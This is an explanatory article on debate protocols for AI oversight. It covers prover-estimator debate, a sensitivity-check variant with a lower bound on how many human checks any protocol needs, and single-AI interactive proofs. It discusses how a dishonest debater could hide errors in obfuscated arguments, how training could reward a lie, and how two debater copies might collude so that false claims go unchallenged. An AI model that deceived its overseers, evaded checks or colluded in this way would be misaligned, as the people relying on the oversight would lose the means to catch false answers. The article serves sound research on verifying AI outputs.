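Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements. In a scientific meta-analysis, for example, researchers often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion depends on a single study, readers have reason to distrust it, even if that study is sound.

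Stability alone would be easy to achieve. In a comment on the announcement, Irving pointed out that one could get many independent pieces of evidence for an answer by rewriting the problem in algebraic form, much as in the proof of Shamir's theorem. Solvability rules this out because Alice could not answer the new subclaims.

### What an honest Alice earns

Suppose Alice correctly says the main claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 10 percent chance, which is 90 percentage points too low. Alice answers "too low" and presents her nine subclaims. Bob then has two options, and he loses either way.

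If the estimator gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is certainly true. This contradicts his earlier estimate of 10 percent, and Alice gains 0.9 × 1/27, or about 0.033.

To stay consistent, he has to get some of the subclaims wrong. Since ρ is 3, at least one of his estimates has to be off by a third of 90 points, or 30. Alice picks the worst one. He can hide his error again, but the next estimate is then off by at least 10 points, and the one after that by at least 3.3. The judge then confirms that the fact is true, and Alice gains 0.033 × 1, the same amount as before, because the weights triple each time the error shrinks to a third.

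Wherever Bob gives in, Alice earns about 0.033, plus a little from the initial reward. If he had said from the start that the main claim was certainly true, she would have earned only the initial reward of 1/81, or about 0.012, so Bob does worse by lying.

The general argument is the same. Suppose Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e, and the probability implied by his estimates for the subclaims is off by e′. Alice then earns, on average, at least (e − e′) times the round's weight. By stability, Bob's estimate for some subclaim is off by at least e′/ρ, and Alice continues with the subclaim whose estimate is furthest off. The next round has ρ times the weight, so what she earns from that error offsets the e′ subtracted in this round. When the rounds are added up, the intermediate errors cancel out.

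The completeness half of the main theorem assumes that the argument is solvable on all but a fraction γ of questions and stable on all but a fraction γ. Then, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least about 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever strategy Bob uses and however much computation he has.

### Stability for usefulness, not for safety

The same calculation shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose the weights still triple, but Alice's true claim is an AND of nine true subclaims at every level. Bob again starts by estimating the claim's probability at 10 percent. He can now spread his error over all nine subclaims, so his estimates are off by 10 percentage points in the next round, then by 1.1 and finally by 0.12. The judge's check earns Alice about 0.0012, and the initial reward brings her total to about 0.0025. This is a fifth of what the theorem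 would guarantee her for a stable argument, even though her claim is true.

Developers could raise the factor to 9 to allow for such arguments. Alice's guaranteed reward would then fall from 1/81 to 1/6,561, and training would have to detect a much smaller difference between honest and dishonest play.

If Alice lies, her reward is limited because she can't tell Bob's estimates from the truth, whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that they need stability for usefulness, not safety. Without it, the protocol may reject correct answers, but it doesn't reward false ones. They accept rejecting some correct answers because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. An honest Alice with an unstable argument has to look for a stable one, and one is enough even if many unstable arguments exist.

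In the code review example, Alice would have to supply a large set of tests. Bob may doubt that any single test shows much, but if the code could be wrong only if most of the tests were misleading, he can't doubt the conclusion without making some estimates that are far from the truth.

### What a dishonest Alice earns

The example with one hidden error was easy, because Bob could see that each subclaim was equally likely to be the false one. A real Alice can make subtler arguments in which some subclaims look weaker than others and the errors depend on each other. The soundness half of the theorem covers all of these. For every Alice strategy, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

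P[her answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that we can make smaller by allowing Bob more computation. The average is over the questions in training as well as the random draws.

In the majority example, with η = 0.05/81, an Alice who answers 60 percent of questions correctly can earn at most 0.65/81. An Alice who is always right and whose arguments are solvable and stable earns at least about 1/81. Training that increases her reward against such a Bob should therefore make her more accurate.

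The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2021. It compares two sets of yes-or-no answers to Alice's subclaims. One set contains the true answers, and the other is drawn at random according to the probabilities Bob estimated. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if every test Alice can carry out gives nearly the same results on both sets, on average over the questions.

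The tests that matter are Alice's own choices of subclaim and direction. If these choices earned her a reward, they would also distinguish the true answers from Bob's draws. Once no such test can tell the two apart, her average reward in each round is close to zero, leaving only the initial reward. That reward is also limited, because from her point of view Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer about as often as the truth does.

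To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build him step by step for a fixed Alice:

1. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, made from Alice's strategy, that tells the truth from a draw from his estimates.
3. If there is one, shift his estimates a little in the direction that makes the test less successful.
4. Repeat until no test works.

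This is online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors in small steps, and there is a proven limit on how many steps it needs. Each step adds to Bob a small piece that runs Alice's strategy and adjusts the estimates, so the limit on steps also limits Bob's size.

But this procedure "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues write. Checking whether a test works in step 2 requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem therefore shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, not how to find him. Ordinary training would have to find him without access to the true answers, as Guan and Hou have tried to do with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

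### The equilibrium

Bob's strategy is built from Alice's, so one that works well against one strategy of Alice's may do badly against another. For this reason, the theorem's guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and the follower (Bob) gives the best reply to it. Alice chooses the strategy that does best when Bob replies in this way.

For suitable values of η and γ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions in every such equilibrium, even if each player plays slightly worse than optimally. The guarantee is 75 percent when ε = 0.05, and raising it to 95 percent would require ε = 0.01.

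The rewards are guaranteed to favour the truth only on average over many debates, so the judge's verdict in a single debate may not show who was right. In the example with a hidden error, the judge usually confirms the fact Alice chose, even though her main claim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. If the reward stays below a known threshold, Alice is not giving enough correct answers with stable arguments. Developers can safely infer the opposite from a higher reward only if Bob plays close to his best reply, because a poorly trained Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn just as much.

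### How large Bob may have to be

The theorem allows Bob to be a circuit of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits. Every gate of this circuit may run Alice's strategy once. The exponential factor is there because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, of which there are 2^q. The theorem is therefore useful only if q stays small while the questions get longer.

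For the majority example, q is 9, d is 3 and ρ is 3. If ε = 0.05, then η = ε/ρ^(d+1) = 0.05/81, or about 0.0006. Then 2^(3q) is about 134 million, 1/η² is about 2.6 million, and q × d² is 81. Their product is about 3 × 10^16, which still has to be multiplied by n.

Brute force would require Bob to check 729 facts. In this example he should do that instead, provided he can predict the judge's answers. The bound is meant for arguments far too large to check.

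In this example, the bound stays above brute force however deep the argument gets. Each further level multiplies the number of facts by q, which is 9. It also multiplies the bound by ρ², which is also 9, and increases the bound's d² factor. If all nine subclaims were true at every level, ρ² would be only 3.24, and the bound would eventually fall below brute force. For a question of 1,000 bits, this would happen at about 42 levels, when the argument has around 10^40 facts.

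These figures are upper limits that leave out constant factors, and a real Bob may need far less computation. If one of nine subclaims is false and nobody knows which, he only has to give each an 8/9 probability of being true and add that exactly one is false. The theorem, however, has to cover the most complicated Alice strategies, and its proof constructs Bob inefficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true in that, for fixed q, d, ρ and ε, he needs a fixed multiple of n runs of her strategy however hard the error is to find, but the multiple they can prove is enormous.

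### The error in the 2025 version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the original paper. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found an error in its main theorem, fixed it and joined as co-authors. The problem was the definition of stability, which limited errors in *conditional* probabilities and now limits errors in *marginal* ones.

The marginal probability of a subclaim is the overall chance that it is true. Its conditional probability is the chance that it is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. In the 2025 protocol, Bob gave conditional probabilities one after another, and the definition covered only errors of at most ε in each, whatever the earlier answers were.

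This prevents Bob from making errors occur together. Suppose a majority is taken over nine inputs, six of them true, with ε = 0.05. If each of the six is wrong with probability at most 5 percent, whatever happened to the others, the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 3.3 percent. The bound on the error is therefore lower for the result than for each input. If only the marginal probabilities are limited, Bob can make the errors come in pairs, which raises the chance of a wrong result to 15 percent.

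Bob can do this in a real debate. He might say that the first subclaim has a 5 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, the second certainly is too. In 95 percent of random draws, the first subclaim comes out true, and Alice then sees nothing unusual about his estimate for the second. The 2025 proof had her pick the largest error she saw in the draw, and combined this with a definition that limited his errors after every possible series of answers, including rare ones.

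The correction changed most of the numbers in the theorem:

| | 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors limited by ε | conditional probabilities | marginal probabilities |
| Possible values of ρ | below 1 | 1 or more |
| Growth of rewards per round | 4 / (ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Bob's size, up to a constant | q × 2^(2q) × n × d² / η² | q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η² |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | more than 1 − 4ε | more than 1 − 5ε |

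With nine subclaims, the new factor makes the bound on Bob's size 512 times larger for the same η, but the rewards are much more even. Previously, with ε = 0.05 and ρ = 1/2 (the value used in the 2025 theorem), rewards grew by a factor of 160 per round, so in a debate with three levels the initial reward was less than two billionths of the final one. In the majority example, the initial reward is now 1/81 of the final one.

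The old definition also excluded more arguments because it required errors to shrink at every level. An AND can't meet that requirement because its errors add up. The corrected theorem covers an AND of nine true subclaims with ρ = 9, but this is no more efficient than checking facts at random, since 9 × 9 × 9 is again 729.

The original 2025 paper included a method for making almost any argument stable, but this result does not hold under the new definition. The method draws on John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Alice would support each fact with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them. Because the pieces are independent, errors in a few of them would rarely change the vote.

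Voting gives no such protection when Bob can make the errors coincide. Suppose an argument is an AND of nine subclaims, each decided by a majority vote over nine pieces of evidence, all favourable. Five pieces must be wrong to overturn a subclaim, so each vote has a ρ of 1.8. Multiplying by 9 for the AND gives 16.2, compared with 9 without voting, so the extra evidence makes the argument less stable in the corrected sense.

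In 2025, the method still depended on knowing that the evidence was independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that nobody could verify this by asking the human-judgement oracle more questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent, and left the question open.

### How much of the problem is solved

In a comment on the announcement, Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed the authors were going to change it. The corrected version has the same title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

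Irving agreed with her comment. He hoped for more experiments with human debaters and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought few people had worked on the details of the problem because most later experiments on supervision had been too weak to detect it.

Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case sketch, pressed Barnes on her reasons. He suggested that she might always have seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, in which case the new theorem would still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think the theorem's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice.

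Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem and did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

Her objection seems right for arguments in which every step has to hold. An honest Alice can show that RSA-2048 is not prime by running Fermat's test, a chain of a few thousand multiplications in which one mistake invalidates the result. If she splits the chain in half at each level, ρ is 2 and there are about 12 levels, so her guaranteed reward is only about one part in 8,000. The protocol still works because the chain is short. Both it and the 2020 rules would offer almost nothing for an honest argument with a trillion such steps.

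The theorem settles a previously open question by showing that a suitable Bob can deny a dishonest Alice the reward without finding the error, and that an honest Alice can still win if she has a stable argument. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends largely on how many true claims have a stable argument that Alice can also defend.

Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. She had come to think it quite possible that her general recipe for constructing them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also found it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she could easily think of exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples and has no compact argument for its translations.

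The other hope was for a protocol that could detect when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding, so that they would quickly know which branch contained any flaw. In her view, this separates a proof about a primality test from a search for factors. Mathematical concepts let the debaters see at once whether a proposed step in the proof is right, even though the full proof may be long and a single error would ruin it. Prover-estimator debate does not use this ability, and treats an unstable argument the same way whether the debaters could find an error in it at a glance or not at all.

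Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge does not. They debate whether the proof uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

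## Debate with a sensitivity check, and the limit on what any protocol can do

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed a guarantee of this kind had to be about the average question, though they had no proof. Ten weeks later, four of the six published a protocol with a guarantee for every question it covers, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li and colleagues). The protocol drops Bob's probability estimates, and he looks only at how Alice's subclaims combine. If small errors could overturn her conclusion too easily, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

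### How a debate runs

Before the debate, developers choose the rule for combining subclaims, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice answers the main question. Each level then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. The rule combines her answers. If the result contradicts what she said about the current claim, she loses.
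3. Bob calculates how sensitive this result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the claim for the next level.

After d levels, a single fact is left. The judge checks it, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

A person must also be able to see that the answers to the subclaims settle the claim above them. Li and colleagues allow the rule to reject splits that are correct but hard to verify, and a debater who proposes such a split loses.

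In prover-estimator debate, ρ measured how sensitive the result was at the true answers, which Bob may not know. Here Bob calculates the sensitivity at the answers Alice has stated, so he has all the information he needs.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob first considers the "sensitive blocks", which are sets of subclaims where reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the result. Suppose the majority answer decides the result, and Alice says that six of nine subclaims are true. Any two of those six form a sensitive block, because reversing both answers leaves only four answers of "true".

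Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that anyone can distribute over the sensitive blocks without overloading a subclaim:

maximise the sum of w_S over all sensitive blocks S, where every w_S is at least 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a sum subject to constraints on other sums. In the example, we can split the six subclaims into three pairs and give each pair a weight of 1, for a total weight of 3.

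Every linear program has a dual, a mirror-image problem with the same optimal value. This one puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

minimise t_1 + … + t_q, where every t_i is at least 0 and, for each sensitive block S, the weights of the subclaims in S add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1/2 on each of the six subclaims is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least two of them. The total is again 3. The sensitivity is at least 3 because of the three pairs and at most 3 because of the six weights, so ρ is exactly 3. Bob divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities, so he draws each of the six subclaims with probability 1/6 and never draws the three that Alice conceded.

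The weights can be fractions because blocks don't always divide evenly. If Alice says that seven of the nine subclaims are true, changing the majority takes three reversals, and only two separate groups of three fit into seven. With fractional weights, the total is 7/3. Fractional weights also ensure that, over several levels, the measure never exceeds the product of its values at each level. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, corrected earlier papers that had assumed the number of separate blocks simply multiplies from level to level. For one function of six variables, that number is 4, but it grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level when the function is nested many times.

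The calculation is most useful when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a claim needs subclaim A and at least two of B, C and D, and Alice says all four are true. The best weights are 1 for A and 1/2 for each of the others, for a total of 2.5, so Bob draws A 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent of the time. If Alice is lying about A alone or about two of the others, Bob draws a false subclaim 40 percent of the time. With equal probabilities, he would draw A only 25 percent of the time.

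Bob can also prove that an argument is too sensitive by listing blocks and weights that add up to more than ρ. He never needs more than q blocks. The judge applies the rule once per block to confirm that the result changes. A dishonest Bob therefore can't defeat a robust argument by claiming that it is too sensitive, as he could by claiming only that there must be an error somewhere.

The method resembles an older idea from query complexity, which studies how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. In Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, a verifier has one string of bits and receives another. It reads each bit of the new string with a certain probability and rejects if it finds any difference. It tries to read as few bits as possible while still noticing whenever the two strings give a function different values. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits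 Tal with an equivalent measure, expressed as a linear program. In the debate, the verifier's own string corresponds to Alice's answers, and the new string corresponds to the truth. Bob can't read the truth directly, so he must continue the debate on the subclaim he has drawn.

### Why a lie survives with probability at most 1 − 1/ρ

Suppose Alice's current claim is false, but her split passes both checks. Let S be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

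Reversing Alice's answers in S makes all her answers true, so the rule then gives the true result. This differs from the result she claimed, so S is a sensitive block, and Bob's weights on S add up to at least 1. His weights total at most ρ, so he draws a subclaim in S with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice is defending another false claim.

Over d levels, the probability that the debate reaches a false fact or Alice fails a check on the way is at least 1/ρ^d. The proof doesn't require anyone to know which subclaims are in S, so Alice gains nothing by hiding her errors from Bob, or even by not knowing where they are herself.

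Here are the results for three levels and nine subclaims per level, if the argument has the same structure throughout:

| Alice's answers | ρ | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, nine true | 1.8 | about 1 in 6 | 25 |
| Majority rule, seven true | 2.33 | about 1 in 13 | 57 |
| Majority rule, six true | 3 | 1 in 27 | 123 |
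| Majority rule, five true | 5 | 1 in 125 | 574 |
| AND rule, nine true | 9 | 1 in 729 | 3,355 |

Alice can't protect a lie by exaggerating. If she says that all nine subclaims are true, her argument looks very robust and easily passes the check. But if most of the subclaims are false, at least five of her answers are wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 5/9.

The judge checks one fact per debate. At ten minutes per fact, 123 debates take about 20 hours, compared with about 120 hours to check all 729 facts. With five of nine true, the debates take almost 96 hours. With the AND rule, they take about 560 hours.

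But the judge can confirm a majority without checking all 729 facts. Alice could name five true subclaims at each level, and the judge could check the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 facts under them. This would take about as long as 123 debates and leave no doubt about the answer, so the random draw saves no time in an example this small.

Debate's advantage appears when each claim splits into more subclaims. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, 66 of which support it. Confirming 50 papers at each of three levels would mean checking 125,000 facts. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, so around 270 debates would give a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim.

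### Compared with prover-estimator debate

The 1/ρ^d bound holds for each question separately, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can only keep her average reward low, so she might still win consistently on some rare kind of question. The per-question bound rules this out, so repeating the debate enough times will very probably expose any false answer. Li and colleagues need O(ρ^d log n) debates to reduce the probability of missing a false answer to less than 1/n, or any other fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the question.

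Bob also needs much less computation. For the majority example, the earlier theorem allowed for a Bob with about 3 × 10^16 gates times the length of the question. Now he solves a small linear program at each of three levels. An honest Alice needs O(d × (T_D + q × T)) time, where T_D is the time to find a split and T is the time to answer a subclaim. In the example, she splits three claims and answers 27 subclaims.

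Li and colleagues also replace the Stackelberg equilibrium with one in dominant strategies, which are best whatever the other debater does. Under a Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob must adapt whenever Alice changes strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. With the sensitivity check, Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so no other strategy can do better.

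Bob's random draw, however, is dominant only if the rules require it or he knows nothing that would improve on it. If he knows which subclaim is false, he would do better to choose it.

Honesty also may not be a dominant strategy for Alice when she has no suitable argument. If every argument she can find for the true answer is too sensitive, she is certain to lose by telling the truth, but she may lose only one debate in 27 by giving the false answer with an argument that passes the check. Training on the results of single debates would then reward the lie. Developers could avoid this by letting her decline to answer without penalty and making the penalty for losing a debate more than 26 times the reward for winning one, so that lying would lose her more than it gained on average.

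The protocol covers the same range of problems as before. Alice still needs an argument that is stable at every level, and she must be able to answer all of its subclaims (solvability). The number of debates still grows as ρ^d, so the protocol is practical only for shallow arguments. With 20 levels and ρ = 3, Bob would catch a false claim about once in 3.5 billion debates. Even with ρ = 1.8, the lowest value possible with a majority of nine, he would catch it about once in 127,000.

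### When Bob can solve the linear program

Nine subclaims form 511 sets, and a computer can go through them almost instantly. But the number doubles with each additional subclaim, and nobody could list the sets for 99 papers. Some rules make it unnecessary to list every set. Gilmer and colleagues point out that only minimal blocks matter, those that contain no smaller block. In the six-of-nine example, these are just the 15 pairs. In a simple majority, all the subclaims that Alice calls true play the same role and so get the same weight, which Bob can calculate by hand.

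For less regular rules, Bob can use a classical fact restated in *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (2020). A linear program with few variables can be solved in polynomial time, even if it has an enormous number of constraints, as long as there is a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. Bob's dual program has only q variables, and a violated constraint is a sensitive block with a total weight below 1. To look for one, he gives each answer i the weight t_i and searches for the set of answers with the smallest total weight whose reversal changes the result.

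How hard this is depends on the rule. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the case where all reversals count equally. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for rules that compare a sum of weighted votes with a threshold, and for a type of decision diagram, a flowchart that tests each input at most once on any path. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

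Unequal costs make weighted votes hard as well. Bob then has to overturn the result at the lowest total cost when individual votes differ in both size and cost. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-complete. However, *An Approximation Algorithm for Covering Linear Programs and its Application to Bin-Packing* (2020) describes a method by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver that approximately solves the linear program if Bob can search for violated constraints approximately. An approximate solution would be good enough for the debate, because if Bob's weights add up to 10 percent more than the minimum, his chance of drawing a false subclaim is still at least 1/(1.1 × ρ).

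Rules that depend on overall human judgement are harder. If a person forms an impression from nine findings without an explicit formula, Bob may have to predict their verdict for all 512 combinations of answers. This is feasible for nine findings but not for 40.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, no protocol can check sensitive arguments with fewer questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, can exchange any number of messages with Alice, and can choose each question in light of the answers so far. Its only limit is that it can ask the human-judgement oracle at most m questions.

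Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, given the oracle's answers. For every such checker, there is then another set of oracle answers that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. If the checker is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both cases, it follows that

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

The AND version of the 729-fact example shows why. If a checker asks about m of the facts, at least one of the 729 has no more than an m/729 chance of being checked. If that fact is false, the main claim is false too, but the checker probably won't notice. Alice needs no skill to exploit this, because she can say exactly what she would say if all the facts were true.

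Under the majority rule, it takes more than one false fact to overturn the main claim. With six true subclaims at every level, Alice relies on 216 facts. We can divide them into 27 groups of eight by following one of three pairs at each level. If all eight facts in a group are false, the main claim is false. For any checker that asks m questions, there is at least one group that it misses with probability at least 1 − m/27. The general proof uses the weights w_S in the same way, to describe a collection of blocks too spread out for any checker to cover.

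For ε = 0.01, the bound requires at least 27 questions for the majority example and 715 for the AND. The protocol uses 123 questions to be 99 percent sure in the majority example, so it isn't exactly optimal. Li and colleagues call it "instance-wise optimal" because ρ^d is the right scale for each argument, if we ignore the extra debates needed for high confidence. They acknowledge that the composition results of Gilmer and colleagues already imply a bound on this scale for ordinary queries, and they extend it to a checker who can talk to Alice.

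The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since an AND of 729 copies of the same question can be checked with one answer. It also assumes that the oracle is a black box, so the checker can learn an answer only by asking that question. If some answers made others more likely, the checker might need fewer questions. The bound applies to one fixed argument. If Alice has a more robust argument for the same claim, it may be much easier to check.

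The bound also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so people don't necessarily have to answer 715 questions to check the AND example. Bob can predict all 729 answers and name a single error, as in doubly-efficient debate, and the judge then asks only one question. But this takes time proportional to q^d, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases. So if every step in an argument has to hold, either a person or a machine that predicts human judgement has to examine nearly all the steps.

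### Primes, proofs and loopholes

In the earlier example, Alice falsely argues that 91 is prime because none of four intervals contains a factor. An AND of four subclaims that she claims are all true has a sensitivity of 4, so she loses if the limit is 3. She would also lose if she made the same argument about 97, which is prime, because Bob's calculation uses only her answers and the rule, and these are the same in both cases. If she instead argues that 91 is not prime because the interval from 6 to 7 contains a factor, the sensitivity is only 1. Bob then sends the debate to that interval with certainty, and she wins.

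Alice could get below the limit by splitting each range in half, since an AND of two true subclaims has a sensitivity of only 2. For RSA-2048, she would need about a thousand halvings to get down to individual divisors, and Bob would have about one chance in 2^1000 of reaching the false one. Developers therefore have to limit depth as well as sensitivity, which they do by fixing the number of levels in advance.

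The lower bound doesn't strictly apply to factoring. Arithmetic determines whether 7 divides 91, so the answers are not a black box. Bob also knows from Fermat's test that 91 is not prime, but the protocol has no step where he could use this.

Mathematical proofs have the same structure. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is false, Bob has only about one chance in a thousand of finding it, whether Alice splits the proof all at once or by repeated halving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already suggested in July that developers could require computer-checked proofs in Lean for precise mathematical claims and use debate for claims supported by a lot of noisy evidence, if every important claim were one of these two kinds.

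They described this as an optimistic hope, and some arguments don't fit either category. The claim that a contract contains no loophole is an AND over its clauses, just as the claim that a large program contains no back door is an AND over its functions. One bad clause or function makes the claim false, but deciding whether a clause is a loophole may take human judgement that nobody can write in Lean. This is a serious gap, because many safety claims say that something harmful is absent. Alice would need a more robust way to support such a claim, perhaps an independent safeguard that limits the damage from a single bad clause. That changes what she is claiming, and it may not always be possible.

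### Is Bob still an opponent?

Li and colleagues point out that Bob only has to understand Alice's argument well enough to draw a subclaim with the right probabilities. He doesn't have to know whether any of her answers is correct, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to find the flawed subclaim himself.

This makes Bob more like an auditor who picks invoices at random than a debate opponent. When the linear program is easy, the judge's computer could solve it and make the draw, so developers would not need a second AI system. They would no longer have to worry that Bob might be weaker than Alice or cooperate with her. They would only have to make sure that Alice can't predict the draw, since otherwise she could put her errors in branches the debate won't visit.

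A second system would still be useful when the program is hard to solve, or when someone has to predict how a person would combine the evidence. But Bob would then be doing a calculation for the judge, without using his ability to recognise a bad argument. In the AND example, an opponent who knows where the error is can expose it in a single debate, while an auditor would expect to need 729. The sensitivity check's guarantee doesn't rely on an opponent's ability to find the weakest point, but the check can't handle the arguments for which that ability matters most.

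Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might get past the limit by using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. Making Alice weaker wouldn't be enough, because the proof of the lower bound works even if she only repeats what she would say about a true claim. Bob would need to know something about which steps are suspicious without asking the oracle about each one. Experienced people often have such knowledge, and Barnes hoped for a protocol that could use it, but nobody has yet defined it in a way that would support a theorem.

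The other suggestion is to relax the assumption that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. For example, people's answers to related questions are rarely independent, and a protocol that relied on a known pattern in them might need fewer questions.

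## Proofs with a single AI and no opponent

The sensitivity check leaves Bob so little to do that a computer could often take his place. In July 2026, before Li and colleagues published the check, Chen and colleagues removed the opponent in their ICML paper *How to Avoid Debate*. In their protocols, a single AI system defends a long computation that includes human judgements. The judge asks the AI random questions and consults people about only a small sample of the judgements. This works if the result tolerates some errors, or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure.

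### Does debate need a truthful debater?

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. They worry most about the last requirement, which they trace to the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim may not be true in every setting.

The debate theorems prove that an honest strategy wins, without assuming that either debater is truthful. Training still has to find that strategy. Suppose both sides are dishonest in doubly-efficient debate. Alice presents a false computation, and Bob objects to a correct step. Alice wins, and the judge accepts a false answer. But Bob could have won by naming the false step, so training that rewards winning should push him towards doing so. This assumes that both debaters try to win and that training finds the winning strategies,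 which is why UK AISI lists "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needs.

The objection about equal abilities applies to some theorems more than others. The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and prover-estimator debate may need Bob to be much larger than Alice. But in doubly-efficient debate, Bob needs only enough time to check the computation, even if Alice has exponentially more time. With the sensitivity check, he only needs to solve a linear program.

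The objection is most convincing about cooperation. If Bob is a copy of Alice and the two learn to help each other, he may stop objecting to false claims, and the theorems apply only if Bob is trying to win. With a single AI, soundness doesn't depend on any system's motives. Alice's honesty matters only for completeness, because someone still has to defend true claims.

### Proofs and arguments

In an interactive proof, Alice is the prover and the judge is the verifier. The judge's questions are random, so Alice can't prepare a lie that fits all of them. She can always convince the judge of a true claim, but her chance of convincing the judge of a false one is at most 2^−σ, where the judge chooses σ. With σ = 7, that chance is less than 1 percent.

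The proof is doubly efficient if an honest Alice needs only polynomial time and the judge needs little more time than it takes to read the question. When the computation queries an oracle, Chen and colleagues also require the judge to make far fewer queries than the computation does.

Cryptographers distinguish proofs from arguments. A proof is sound against every Alice, even one with unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against an Alice limited to polynomial time, and only if some cryptographic assumption holds. A common assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions turn a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

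Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs but are more efficient. Blockchains already use them widely. For AI safety, the assumption that the hash function is secure deserves more caution, because Alice might be better at mathematics than the people who believe it. But an AI system that could find collisions would also threaten much of computer security.

### The latest proofs without oracles

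Shamir's theorem covers all of PSPACE with one prover, but its protocol is far from doubly efficient. If a computation uses S bits of memory, Alice's work grows at least as fast as 2^(c · S log S) for some constant c > 0, even if the computation takes much less time.

*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, a June 2026 preprint by Chen, Hong and colleagues, reduced the time Alice needs for a wide range of computations. Its theorem covers any computation that uses polynomial memory and takes T = n^(O(log n)) steps on a question of length n. Alice needs time polynomial in T, and the judge needs time polynomial in n. The previous best result, from 2025, allowed only T = n^(O(√(log n / log log n))) steps.

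"Efficient" here is relative to the length of the computation. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, which is more steps than any machine could carry out. A 2016 result already covered computations with polynomially many steps, so the advance mostly concerns computations too long for a polynomial-time Alice.

As in the halving game, Alice first divides the computation into pieces and describes the memory at the end of each. Without Bob to point to a false piece, the judge has to check all the pieces together, because a random sample would probably miss a single false one.

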